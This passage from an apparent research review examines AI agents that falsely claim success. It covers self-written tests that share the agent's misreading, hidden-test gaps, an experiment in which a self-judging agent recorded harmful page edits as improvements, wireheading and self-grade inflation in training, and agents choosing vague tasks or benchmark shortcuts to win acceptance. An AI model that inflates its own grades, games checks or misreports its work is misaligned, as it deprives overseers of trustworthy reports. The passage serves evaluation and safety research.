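Advani also asked language models to judge the attempts and scored their judgments with AUROC. For customer service, AUROC is the chance that a judge considers a randomly chosen false success more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

The best model judge scored 0.64 on tau2-bench. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to trust confident closing messages, which appear in both false and real successes. A simple program that learned word patterns from labelled attempts scored 0.83. If people had time to review only a tenth of the attempts, this program would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge. However, half of the attempts it flagged were real successes, and it did worse when it was moved from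 airline conversations to retail ones.

On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54, which is close to guessing. Advani tested the judges on 100 false successes and 100 attempts in which the agent admitted failure, so every attempt had failed. A judge that recognised this and rejected all 200 with equal confidence would score exactly 0.5. The judges therefore couldn't tell which failed agents had claimed success, but they may still have been able to tell failure from success.

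The AppWorld judges also saw only the commands the agent had sent to the apps, not the state of the apps afterwards. An evaluator like Rajasekaran's, which opens the application and tries it, has far more evidence to judge by.

### Tests that share the author's mistake

Some agents finish without running their program. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. Telling an agent to run its code is a simple remedy, but an agent that tests its code carefully against the wrong standard is harder to deal with.

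Suppose an online shop charges $4 for delivery but delivers free if the customer pays at least $50 for the goods. Members get 10% off. A coding agent misreads the $50 minimum as applying to the price before the discount, then writes the code and three tests.

| Basket | Code returns | Agent's test expects | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40, not a member | $44.00 | $44.00 | $44.00 |
| $60, not a member | $60.00 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
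| $52, member | $46.80 | $46.80 | $50.80 |

All three tests pass. In the last one, the member pays $46.80 for the goods, which is less than $50, so the shop should add $4. The test's expected total is wrong because it comes from the same misreading as the code. More tests won't help if the agent works out their expected totals the same way. The tests can catch a slip, such as typing 5 instead of 50, but not a misunderstanding.

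A fresh session that writes tests from the request, without seeing the code, might read the rule correctly, but it may make the same mistake if it uses the same model. Someone who knows the shop's rule could write a test that exposes the fault, but the test would have to use a member's basket between $50 and about $55.50, because both readings give the same total outside that range.

Agents can also leave out the most important test. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project for which Claude wrote 154 tests, but none covered the main thing users did with the software.

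### Agents' own tests compared with hidden tests

Researchers can measure this gap by hiding a set of tests from the agent and running them after it finishes. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 attempts by Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to fix bugs in existing software. It checked whether the code passed the hidden tests at the point when the agent first ran a test that passed.

| What the agent had tested | Share of attempts | Code that passed the hidden tests |
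|---|---|---|
| The part of the test suite that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
| Other tests in the project | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
| Unclear | 22% | 70% |

Choosing the right part of the test suite helped, but 28% of those repairs were still wrong. Agents rarely recovered after a misleading pass. With one harness, 25% to 34% of the attempts that passed a self-test had faulty code at the time, and only 2% to 6% later reached a correct repair.

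Agents also miss mistakes when they build new features. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gave ten agents 73 features to develop over two to ten stages. The agents could run their own tests but never saw the results of the hidden ones. They passed the hidden tests at 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features passed the hidden tests for the whole feature. The agents' own tests rarely covered earlier stages. Even a test that covers the right behaviour can check for the wrong result, as in the delivery example.

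Agents that set up existing software make similar mistakes. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a benchmark in which 102 of 181 failures occurred because the agent stopped after checks that did not fully cover the task. It also cites a study in which 90% of software projects passed a check that only read the code for missing components, but 38% passed when the researchers loaded the components.

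A coding agent can wrongly declare its work finished without tampering with the tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents, which edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected for tasks that asked for new tests. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and an agent's version of the tests never passed when the project's original tests failed. Even so, some agents claimed to have finished work that passed none of the hidden tests.

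### When someone else writes the tests

Tests written by someone else avoid the shared misunderstanding, but they can still leave gaps. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a specification and visible tests. For a database, the visible tests checked each type of command separately, while hidden tests combined several commands in one query. The specification required both, so a correct program would pass both sets.

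Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Agents scored much lower on the hidden tests, and the gap grew with program size. For tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gaps were about 21 percentage points. For those with more than 25,000 lines, gaps reached 100 points, meaning the program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap. Some agents took deliberate shortcuts, but an agent that honestly tries to build a database and fails to make its parts work together produces the same gap. The gap therefore measures how much passing tests overstate the program's quality, whatever the cause.

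Visible tests can also affect what an agent builds. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a software library, which is code for other programs to use. Agents without access to the tests left parts of the library unbuilt, while those with access put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing.

### Building on unnoticed mistakes

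Wrongly declaring a task finished does more damage when the next task depends on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this with ten agents, including some of the strongest models of late 2026. They took 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. Each request started a new session, which began with the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

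On average, the agents completed 95% of the requests when they received them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Part of this drop is expected, because an agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent requests would complete all of them only 36% of the time. The agents completed a similar share of the chains, 39%, without a mistake. In the other completed chains, they repaired their mistakes by the end.

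Such repairs were uncommon because the agents usually hadn't detected the mistakes. They declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. Later requests then had to build on the faulty code. The table shows how often two models completed a request, depending on how many earlier requests in the chain had failed.

| Failed requests beneath the new one | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
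|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| One | 93.6% | 92.2% |
| Two | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| Three or more | 78.1% | 61.1% |

Chains with many failures may also come from harder projects, which would exaggerate the effect. Cuadron and Gupta therefore gave agents the same requests on code from the original developers. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the agents' broken code than on the developers' code. They did nearly as well on agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests as on the developers' code, so the unnoticed mistakes caused most of the extra failures.

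In FeatureArc, the agent kept the same session throughout, but it failed to notice an earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage. Having its earlier work in the session was evidently not enough to make the agent check it.

Asking a model to review the code helped little. When Cuadron and Gupta showed models a finished piece of work without naming its author, the models judged it correctly 53% of the time. Rajasekaran's evaluator seems to have done much better, perhaps because it had agreed criteria, a running application and a prompt that a person had repeatedly corrected. Also, many of the faults it caught were visible to anyone who tried the program, whereas the builder's own tests had often missed the mistakes in the chains.

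An external check helped more, even when it gave almost no information. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one attempt at a repair. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes with this message alone, and between a quarter and a half when the message also named the failing test. But the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked.

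## An experiment that changed only what the judge could see

Hidden tests can show whether a coding agent's program works, but not whether it achieves a wider aim, such as attracting customers. In an experiment on a task with this kind of aim, Park and Choi kept the agent and the task the same but changed how the system decided whether each piece of work had succeeded.

The idea came from a web service that an agent had run for about six weeks and 61 cycles of work. The agent judged its own cycles and accepted any that produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. After the service switched to an outside check of real results, the agent turned from writing analyses to releasing changes. But the switch changed the standard of success as well as the judge, and this was a single case without a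 comparison. Park and Choi treat it only as the motivation for their experiment.

### The sign-up page

The agent's task was to edit a small website so that more visitors signed up. It could change the landing page, the sign-up steps and the marketing text. People set this goal, and the agent chose each change.

A program played the part of the visitors and counted the sign-ups, which marketers call conversions. It looked at four features: whether the page had a clear button asking visitors to act, how large the page was, how many steps the sign-up took, and how long the text was. It combined these into a weighted score *s* and turned the score into a probability of signing up with a logistic function, which in its standard form is:

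*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

The agent did not know the weights. The simulated visitors and their random numbers stayed the same throughout a run, so the count could change only when the page changed.

Park and Choi put the agent and the simulator on separate networks so that the agent could not read or alter the count. To test the barrier, they placed a secret string of characters on the simulator's side and confirmed before every run that the agent could not fetch it. The string never appeared in the agent's files or output.

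Each run had six cycles. In each cycle, the agent changed the page and a judge accepted or rejected the change. The system kept accepted changes, undid rejected ones, and gave the agent feedback before its next attempt. The simulator recorded the true effect of every change, whichever judge the run used.

### Three judges

Park and Choi tried three judges, each in three runs. One accepted a change whenever the agent had edited the files and explained why the edits would help.

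Another judge was a stronger language model. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, a comparison of the old and new versions, and its own earlier verdicts, but it could not see the conversion count. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default, and beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier.

The remaining judge was a rule that accepted a change only if the count had risen. The table combines the three runs for each judge. Conversions are averages, and the starting average was 33.3.

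| | Agent's own report | Stronger model | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of accepted changes that did not help | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Unhelpful changes that the judge accepted | 10 of 10 (100%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Helpful changes that the judge accepted | 8 of 8 (100%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Highest conversions reached | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
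| Final conversions | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The setup guarantees the 0%, so it is not a finding. The rule accepts a change only if the count rises, and the same count determines whether the change helped. The rule therefore cannot accept an unhelpful change or reject a helpful one, and conversions can never fall.

The 56% doesn't measure skill in judging either, because a judge that accepts everything lets through whatever share of bad changes the agent makes. Across all three versions, the agent claimed that each of its 54 changes would raise conversions, and about 30 did not.

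Only the stronger model had to tell good changes from bad ones without seeing the result, and it did so poorly. It accepted 4 of the 10 unhelpful changes and 5 of the 8 helpful ones, where coin tosses would on average have accepted 5 and 4. One different verdict in each group would have put it at chance.

The model accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean improvement, but the banner made the page heavier and conversions fell by 23. It also rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 conversions, because it suspected that they had broken some links. The model could work out the page size and text length from the files, but not how strongly each affected sign-ups, because those weights were in the simulator.

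### Six recorded improvements

One run with the agent as its own judge shows how the errors add up.

| Cycle | Change | Effect | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two steps before sign-up | +14 | 47 |
| 2 | Added a new headline and a clear button | +48 | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | +9 | 104 |
| 4 | Added text about other customers above the button | −6 | 98 |
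| 5 | Put an email box on the landing page | −1 | 97 |
| 6 | Added a quotation from a named customer | −6 | 91 |

The agent recorded six improvements, but only three of the changes helped. Those three came first and removed obvious obstacles, so changes that sounded sensible also worked. After that, the agent kept making changes that marketing advice would support, but each one slightly reduced conversions. Because it had recorded these as improvements too, it had no reason to stop at 104 or to go back.

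### A task with visible requirements

The stronger model might have failed because it was a poor judge or because it lacked the evidence. To find out which, Park and Choi gave the same three judges a task where the page itself showed whether the agent had succeeded. Every judge received the list of what the page had to have: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text.

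The stronger model now made no mistakes. Once the page met all five requirements, the agent kept polishing the wording, and the model rejected these changes because they met no further requirement. When the system accepted changes based on the agent's own report, 50% of them still did not help. The agent's reports were therefore unreliable even when it had everything it needed to check them.

In an earlier version of this test, 17% of the changes that the stronger model accepted did not help. That model had received shortened files and no comparison with the previous page, so it could accept a change that had not helped because the page already met the requirements. Voyager's critic had a similar problem with items that the agent already owned.

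The control supports the idea that missing evidence caused the model's errors on the main task. But checking five listed requirements is easier than predicting what visitors will do, so the two tasks differ in difficulty as well as in what the judge can see.

### Accept or reject, without the numbers

The measured result could have helped in two ways. It kept bad changes off the page, and it showed the agent how many conversions each change had gained or lost, which the agent might have used to choose better changes.

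Park and Choi therefore ran three more trials in which the agent learned only whether the system had accepted its change. These runs ended with 122, 104 and 104 conversions, an average of 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent also saw the numbers. Half of its changes did not help, compared with 56% before. Most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting bad changes, though a moderate effect from seeing the numbers could easily go undetected in three runs.

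A bare rejection is more useful on the sign-up page than in the skill-writing experiments described earlier, where the agent had to repair a complicated skill. Here, the system restores the last good version and the agent can try something else.

### What three short runs can support

Nine runs of six cycles, all with one agent model, are too few to establish how much better one judge is than another. The three runs that used the measured result ended at 130, 117 and 92 conversions, and the lowest is only one more than the 91 in the self-judged run above. In an early version of the set-up, rejected changes stayed on the page, so even an accurate verdict could not protect it, and final conversions did not differ clearly between the judges.

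Park and Choi also changed their main measure after registering a draft of their plan. The draft counted an accepted change as a failure only if its effect was exactly zero. Under that definition, all three judges would have scored 0% on the main task, because every unhelpful change that the two other judges accepted had reduced conversions. The published figures count harmful changes too, which is more sensible, and the paper gives the results under both definitions. However, the main comparison is exploratory rather than a test of a prediction fixed in advance.

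The simulator is a bigger limitation. It has no feature for testimonials, so a customer's quotation could affect the count only through page size and text length, whereas real visitors might be reassured by it. With different weights in the simulator, the agent would have made fewer harmful changes, and the stronger model might have judged more of them correctly. Park and Choi accept that the size of the gap depends on the weights and claim only that a gap exists.

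Two of their conclusions don't depend on the exact weights. If an agent reports success every time, its reports give no information about which changes worked. A judge that sees only the page has to guess how visitors will respond, however carefully it reads, though the experiment doesn't show that every such judge would guess badly.

### The same judge with and without the evidence

In the comparison between the stronger model and the measured result, the judge also changes from a language model to a simple rule. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran a larger and cleaner test, giving the same model the same instructions with and without the material it needed to check an answer.

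In one test, judges had to decide whether a source document supported a claim. The score averages the share of bad claims a judge flagged and the share of good claims it left alone, so 0.5 is chance. Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the document did much better than the best judge without it, so on this task what a judge could see mattered more than its ability.

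A judge may need only a small part of the evidence. In one test, a judge checked answers to questions using only the source sentences most relevant to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms.

Kumar and colleagues also found that feedback from a judge that can't see the evidence can be worse than no feedback. Two models wrote answers to instructions whose requirements a program could check, then revised them. Feedback from a judge that saw only the answers reduced the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%. The feedback led the models to break 331 requirements they had already met, compared with 56 when they revised without it. Few real judges see as little as this one did, but hiding only the requirements from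 the judge, while showing it the rest of the request, did nearly as much damage.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested whether a judge of code repairs does better when it cannot see the agent's own account of its work. The paper compared verdicts given when the judge saw the agent's message about the repair with verdicts given when the judge saw an unrelated message from the same agent. For three judge models, the share of faulty repairs accepted changed by between −1.2 and +0.7 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. Removing a misleading message may therefore achieve little unless the judge gets better evidence instead.

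Better evidence does not help a judge that overlooks it. The best model judge in Advani's AppWorld test did little better than guessing, even when reminded that commands that only read data cannot complete a task that requires a change. A simple program trained on labelled examples scored 0.95 out of 1 on the same data. You et al. compared five judges that carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict and found uneven gains.

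### Predicting real visitors

Real visitors are hard to predict too. Engineers at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, reported in 2013 that fewer than a third of the ideas they tested changed the measure those ideas were meant to improve. They used A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different visitors and compare the results.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked a language model to pick the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots. Its agreement with the results was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 159 of the tests, a model that cost 2.8 times as much did no better. Fifteen human experts scored at about chance, so the task is hard for people too.

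A model with more relevant training may do much better. Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026), in *Squoosh Bench*, trained a model on records of how people use websites and had it simulate 1,000 shoppers on each version of a page. The model correctly predicted the outcomes of 84% of 318 real tests, where the possible outcomes were a win for either version or no clear result. Three general models scored 51% to 62%, and always choosing the new version would have scored 43%.

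The company that built this model also evaluated it, and does not know how much the tested sites overlap with the training data. But if the finding holds up, Park and Choi go too far when they call access to the real result a structural requirement. Their judge lacked information about how visitors respond, and training on the behaviour of real people is another way to supply it. Predictions can still be wrong about a particular page, so they are most useful for choosing which changes to measure.

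Measurements of real visitors also contain random error, which the simulator removed. If 1,000 people see each version of a page, and the true sign-up rates are 10% for the old version and 9.4% for the new one, the expected counts are 100 and 94, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 13. The worse page would get more sign-ups in about three in ten tests. A rule that accepts any increase would then keep it, so the rate that the table gives as 0% would be higher on a real website.

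In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) examined 67 comparisons from marketing tests at a large online shop. They estimated that a repeated test would favor the same option as the first only 69% of the time. Including more visitors would make the result more reliable but slow each cycle.

They also tried to replace the visitors with a language model that played 1,000 real customers in each test. It predicted the right direction 70% of the time. However, it tended to predict improvements, and always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time. They did not consider this clear evidence that the model could tell which changes would work.

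### When the measurement is too narrow

The third change in the self-judged run removed a verification step, which the simulator scored as an improvement because more visitors finished signing up. In another run, the agent removed email verification, and the stronger model rejected the change on the grounds that it would only add unverified sign-ups. The simulator recorded a gain of 7, so this sensible verdict is a false rejection in the published figures. If the change is reclassified as harmful, the model wrongly rejected two of seven helpful changes rather than three of eight.

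The agent could not tamper with the count, but the count left out something a real website's owner would care about. Similarly, a bug in an experiment at Bing made the search results much worse but raised revenue per user by over 30%. People clicked on more advertisements and had to search again, so a judge that looked only at revenue would have kept the bug.

In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on such experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that judging results by revenue alone could lead a company to cover its site with advertisements. Bing therefore weighs revenue against measures of user experience, such as how often people come back.

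Simulated customers can make a narrow measure worse. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared them with real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service who had talked to an AI sales agent. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept considering the purchase 75% of the time, and the real ones 45%. Pressure would therefore look more effective in the simulation than it is. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that optimising models for simulated audiences, on tasks that included sales and social media, improved performance slightly and increased deception sharply.

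For the sign-up page, a better measure would be the number of people who confirm their email address and still use the service a month later. The agent would then have to wait a month to learn whether a change had worked. If it kept editing the page in the meantime, it would be hard to tell which change had caused the result.

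## Why grading one's own goals rewards the wrong tasks

Park and Choi's agent reported every change as an improvement, including those that reduced sign-ups. These reports don't show whether the agent was mistaken or its work had shifted towards whatever its judge would accept. False reports of success can come from error, selection or optimisation, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### Error, selection and optimisation

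An agent can make an honest mistake in judging its own work without any incentive to do so. The coding agent that misread the rule for free delivery would have written the same faulty code and tests even if its verdict had no consequences. Better evidence or a better judge can catch such mistakes.

A system that retries until its judge accepts the result, or that stores only accepted work, collects failures that the judge wrongly accepted. No attempt has to be designed to fool the judge, because repeated tries alone can get a failed attempt accepted, even when the task is impossible.

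Optimisation makes later attempts more like the accepted ones, so the agent produces more of the failures that the judge wrongly accepts.

Selection and optimisation both require acceptance to have consequences. When the model is frozen, an accepted attempt goes into the skill library, and the agent stops retrying and moves on to its next task. The model's parameters stay the same, so it is no more likely to seek acceptance in its next session. Within a session, it can still revise its work to get a better verdict, because it reads the judge's scores and comments before it writes the next version. When the model is being trained, acceptance produces reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely in all later sessions, including on tasks that the judge has never assessed.

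### An agent that writes its own reward

The worry that an agent might seek a favorable verdict instead of doing the task predates language-model agents. In 2011, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the box as a function *d*: *O* → *O*, which maps each observation to another.

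Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use a "delusion box", which lets an agent control its own observations. An agent that maximises reward would use the box because it gets a constant reward of 1 with it and an average below 1 without it. An agent that tries to reach a goal quickly can use the box to make itself see the goal at once. An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses the box, because the box's output is easier to predict than the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that an agent that seeks knowledge is a partial exception, because it may learn more from an unpredictable world than from observations that its own code produces. *Model-based Utility Functions* points out that these arguments are not complete proofs.

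*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the two rewards involved. The inner reward *ř* = *u*(*s*) is the true value of the state *s* to the person the agent works for. The agent receives only the observed reward:

*r* = *d*ₛ(*ř*)

If the agent has set its sensor to always report a reward of 1, the reported reward is 1 whatever the true reward is. A training algorithm that receives only the reported reward cannot distinguish this from excellent work.

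An agent that grades itself can raise its reward without tampering with a sensor, because it writes the grade as part of its ordinary output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) formalizes this as a decision problem. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Each action in the problem is a pair (*y*, *g*), where *y* is an answer and *g* is the model's grade for it, from 0 to 1. The designers want the reward to reflect the quality of *y*, but the model receives *g*.

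Africa and Ting assume that a top grade always earns 1, that the model can always give one, and that honest work earns at most some amount *m* on average, where *m* is less than 1. Each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by a discount *γ*, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Their proof then has three steps:

1. Giving the top grade every time earns 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *γ*). No strategy can earn more.
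2. Working honestly once and then acting in the best possible way earns at most *m* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*).
3. The top grade is therefore better by at least 1 − *m*, which is more than 0.

For example, if *m* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.9, getting the top grade at every step earns 10 in total, while one honest step followed by the best possible future earns at most 9.8.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. If one action always gets the maximum reward and every honest action gets less, the first is better in any single step. The proof also shows that planning ahead cannot change this, because honest work can't lead to future rewards above the maximum. It does not show that a model will learn in training to give itself the top grade. The assumptions also fail for a task the model always gets right, because the honest grade is then also the maximum, 1.

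Once the model always gives itself the top grade of 1, good answers and nonsense get the same reward. Training then does nothing to improve the answers or to stop them from getting worse, though the proof doesn't imply that they will be bad.

### Paid and unpaid self-grades

Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines its reward |
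|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts for self-grading, so comparing them separates ordinary overconfidence from the effect of rewarding high grades.

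In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, grade inflation was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest.

The figure of 0.92 overstates the problem because the "accuracy" of a summary here is its ROUGE score, which measures how many words it shares with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words gets a low score, and even the Control model, which trained on ROUGE directly, reached only about 0.20. A model that fairly rated a summary with that score at 0.75 would seem to inflate its grade by 0.55, the same amount as in the Honest condition.

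The 0.37 difference between Selfgrade and Honest is a better estimate of what payment did. It probably combines a rise in grades with a fall in accuracy. If the Honest summaries were about as accurate as the Control ones, paying for grades raised the average grade by about 0.2 and lowered accuracy by about 0.15. ROUGE's strictness can't explain the fall in accuracy, because all three conditions used the same measure.

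The film reviews show less inflation than the summaries, but the evidence is more reliable because each review has a right answer. Inflation was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and close to zero or negative in Honest. Africa and Ting conclude that ambiguous tasks encourage more inflation. This is plausible, but comparing the two tasks can't establish it because ROUGE raises the measured inflation for summaries.

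Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right in Selfgrade while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat good work and high grades as separate sources of reward. But a right answer earned no reward by itself in this condition, so Mistral may have kept a skill it already had.

These were short training runs with small models. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate even grades that earn no reward if it recognised that they could affect people's trust or a decision to deploy it.

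### Rising scores without training

A judge's scores can also become a worse measure of quality when the model's weights don't change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model revise and judge 23 college application essays written by people. The model commented on each essay, scored it from 1 to 10, and rewrote it using the comments and score, repeating this cycle five times. Three human raters also scored each version by the same criteria, without seeing earlier versions.

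GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. As the rewriting went on, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only area where the human raters and the model both found steady improvement. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by a smaller margin, and the human scores for its later versions were still rising.

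Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, so editing leads to essays that both misjudge. One of their results counts against this explanation. They gave the same essays to another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one version at a time, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the model had a blind spot for the essays themselves, this copy should have overrated them too.

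The judge's memory of the earlier rounds therefore seems to matter. The history showed that the author had made the changes the judge requested, which may have biased the judge toward treating the new draft as better. But memory alone doesn't explain the result. When the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant, even when the judge saw more rounds than the author. With only 23 essays in each version of the experiment, a real gap could have gone undetected. One precaution is to have a fresh copy of the model judge each draft without the history.

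Both models in this experiment date from 2023. Later evidence comes from coding agents that repeatedly revised programs to improve an easily computed measure of performance. In an earlier version of their SpecBench work, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that the measure improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to optimise code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts to optimise algorithms. The agents received feedback from running the code instead of a model's opinion of it, so this doesn't replicate the essay experiment. It does show that repeated revision can raise a score without improving the work, even when the score doesn't come from the agent.

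### Choosing tasks that the judge will accept

In all these experiments, people chose the task. An agent that chooses its own can get more work accepted by picking tasks on which its judge is easily satisfied. If *p* is the chance that the solver succeeds, *s* the chance that the judge accepts a success and *f* the chance that it accepts a failure, the chance of acceptance is:

*A* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

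Suppose a coding agent maintains an online shop and can choose among three tasks. It could make the payment page load within a second, which would be useful but hard, make the shop "more welcoming", which is vague, or correct a spelling mistake at the bottom of a page, which is trivial. The figures in the table are invented but plausible, and *s* is 0.95 for all three tasks.

| Task | Chance of success (*p*) | Acceptance of failures (*f*) | Accepted by the agent's own judge | Accepted by a perfect external check |
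|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Vague | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.815 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The judge accepts most failures on the vague task because almost any change to a page could count as more welcoming. If the agent earns a reward for each accepted task, it earns the most from the trivial task, nearly as much from the vague one, and about a third as much from the useful one. Almost every acceptance of the trivial task is correct, but about 88% of acceptances of the vague task are false completions.

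With a perfect external check, the vague task earns the least reward of the three. But the trivial task still earns more than three times as much as the useful one, because the agent actually completes it and the check doesn't measure whether the task was worth doing.

Selection can produce the same result without training. Suppose the agent begins with equal numbers of trivial, vague and useful tasks, then chooses each round's tasks in proportion to those accepted in the round before. After five such rounds with its own judge, 67% of its tasks are trivial, 33% are vague and 0.3% are useful. With the perfect external check, 99.7% are trivial and still only 0.3% are useful.

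Optimisation adds a further problem within each task. If the chance of success rises by Δ*p* and the acceptance of failures by Δ*f*, the chance of acceptance changes by approximately:

Δ*A* ≈ (*s* − *f*)Δ*p* + (1 − *p*)Δ*f*

A ten-point rise in real success raises acceptance by 9 points on the useful task but by only 1.5 points on the vague one. On the vague task, a ten-point rise in *f*, the share of failures the judge accepts, raises acceptance by 9 points. Training on vague tasks therefore rewards a model much more for convincing the judge than for succeeding. When a model gives the same answer to every problem and a majority vote grades it, the vote accepts every failure, so *f* reaches 1.

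This model applies only if acceptance influences which tasks the agent chooses, and many designers avoid that. Voyager's task proposer follows instructions to find new and harder tasks, and the proposers in R-Zero and Absolute Zero receive more reward when the solver sometimes fails. Such rewards remove the incentive to propose easy tasks, but they can favour confusing ones, such as the Lean theorems padded with alternatives.

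The perfect check of the vague task is also unrealistic. To test whether the shop had become more welcoming, someone would have to define "welcoming", perhaps as more visitors returning within a month, and the agent would then have a different, more definite task. Systems that require external checks often exclude vague tasks, as Voyager excluded building. This prevents many false completions, but it also excludes worthwhile goals that nobody knows how to measure.

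### What a novelty bonus changes

Designers can discourage an agent from repeating easy tasks by adding a bonus for tasks unlike its earlier ones. Suppose each task has a novelty score from 0 to 1, and an accepted task earns 1 plus ten times its novelty. The table gives the average reward per attempt, using the acceptance rates above.

| Task | Novelty | Reward with the agent's own judge | Reward with a perfect external check |
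|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.8 | 2.88 | 2.70 |
| Vague | 0.9 | 8.15 | 1.00 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.88 | 1.98 |

The bonus works as intended with the external check, and the useful task earns the highest reward. But when the agent uses its own judge, the vague task earns almost three times as much reward as the useful one. The agent can keep inventing new vague aims, and its judge will accept most of them.

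The bonus also has to be large. With these figures and an external check, the trivial task yields the highest reward until the maximum bonus is nearly five times the basic reward for completing a task.

The result depends on how the system measures novelty. If it compares only wording, correcting a spelling mistake on one page and correcting another on the next page might each score 0.8. The trivial task would then earn 8.91 under the external check and be the most attractive again. LMA3's count of differently worded goals had the same weakness. If a system gives the bonus for every new attempt, even failed ones, the agent can also earn it from impossible tasks.

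The web service that led to Park and Choi's experiment may be an example of an agent grading its own work by novelty. The agent accepted any cycle that produced a new analysis, and new analyses are easy to invent and hard to reject.

### Cheating when other people set the task

External checks stop an agent from earning reward just by declaring success, but they don't remove gaming altogether. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that every check reduces a complicated aim to a simpler score, so different kinds of work can receive the same score. For example, a program that compares only final answers gives full marks both to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented explanation. If the guess takes less effort, optimisation will tend to favour it.

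*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts when other people have written both the task and the test. Seven agents built prediction models from tables of artificial data and tried to improve their scores on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that could raise this score but would fail on hidden data. In one task, records from the same source, such as one device, appeared in both the training data and the public test set. An agent could look up the device's usual value instead of learning to predict it, but the lookup doesn't work for a new device.

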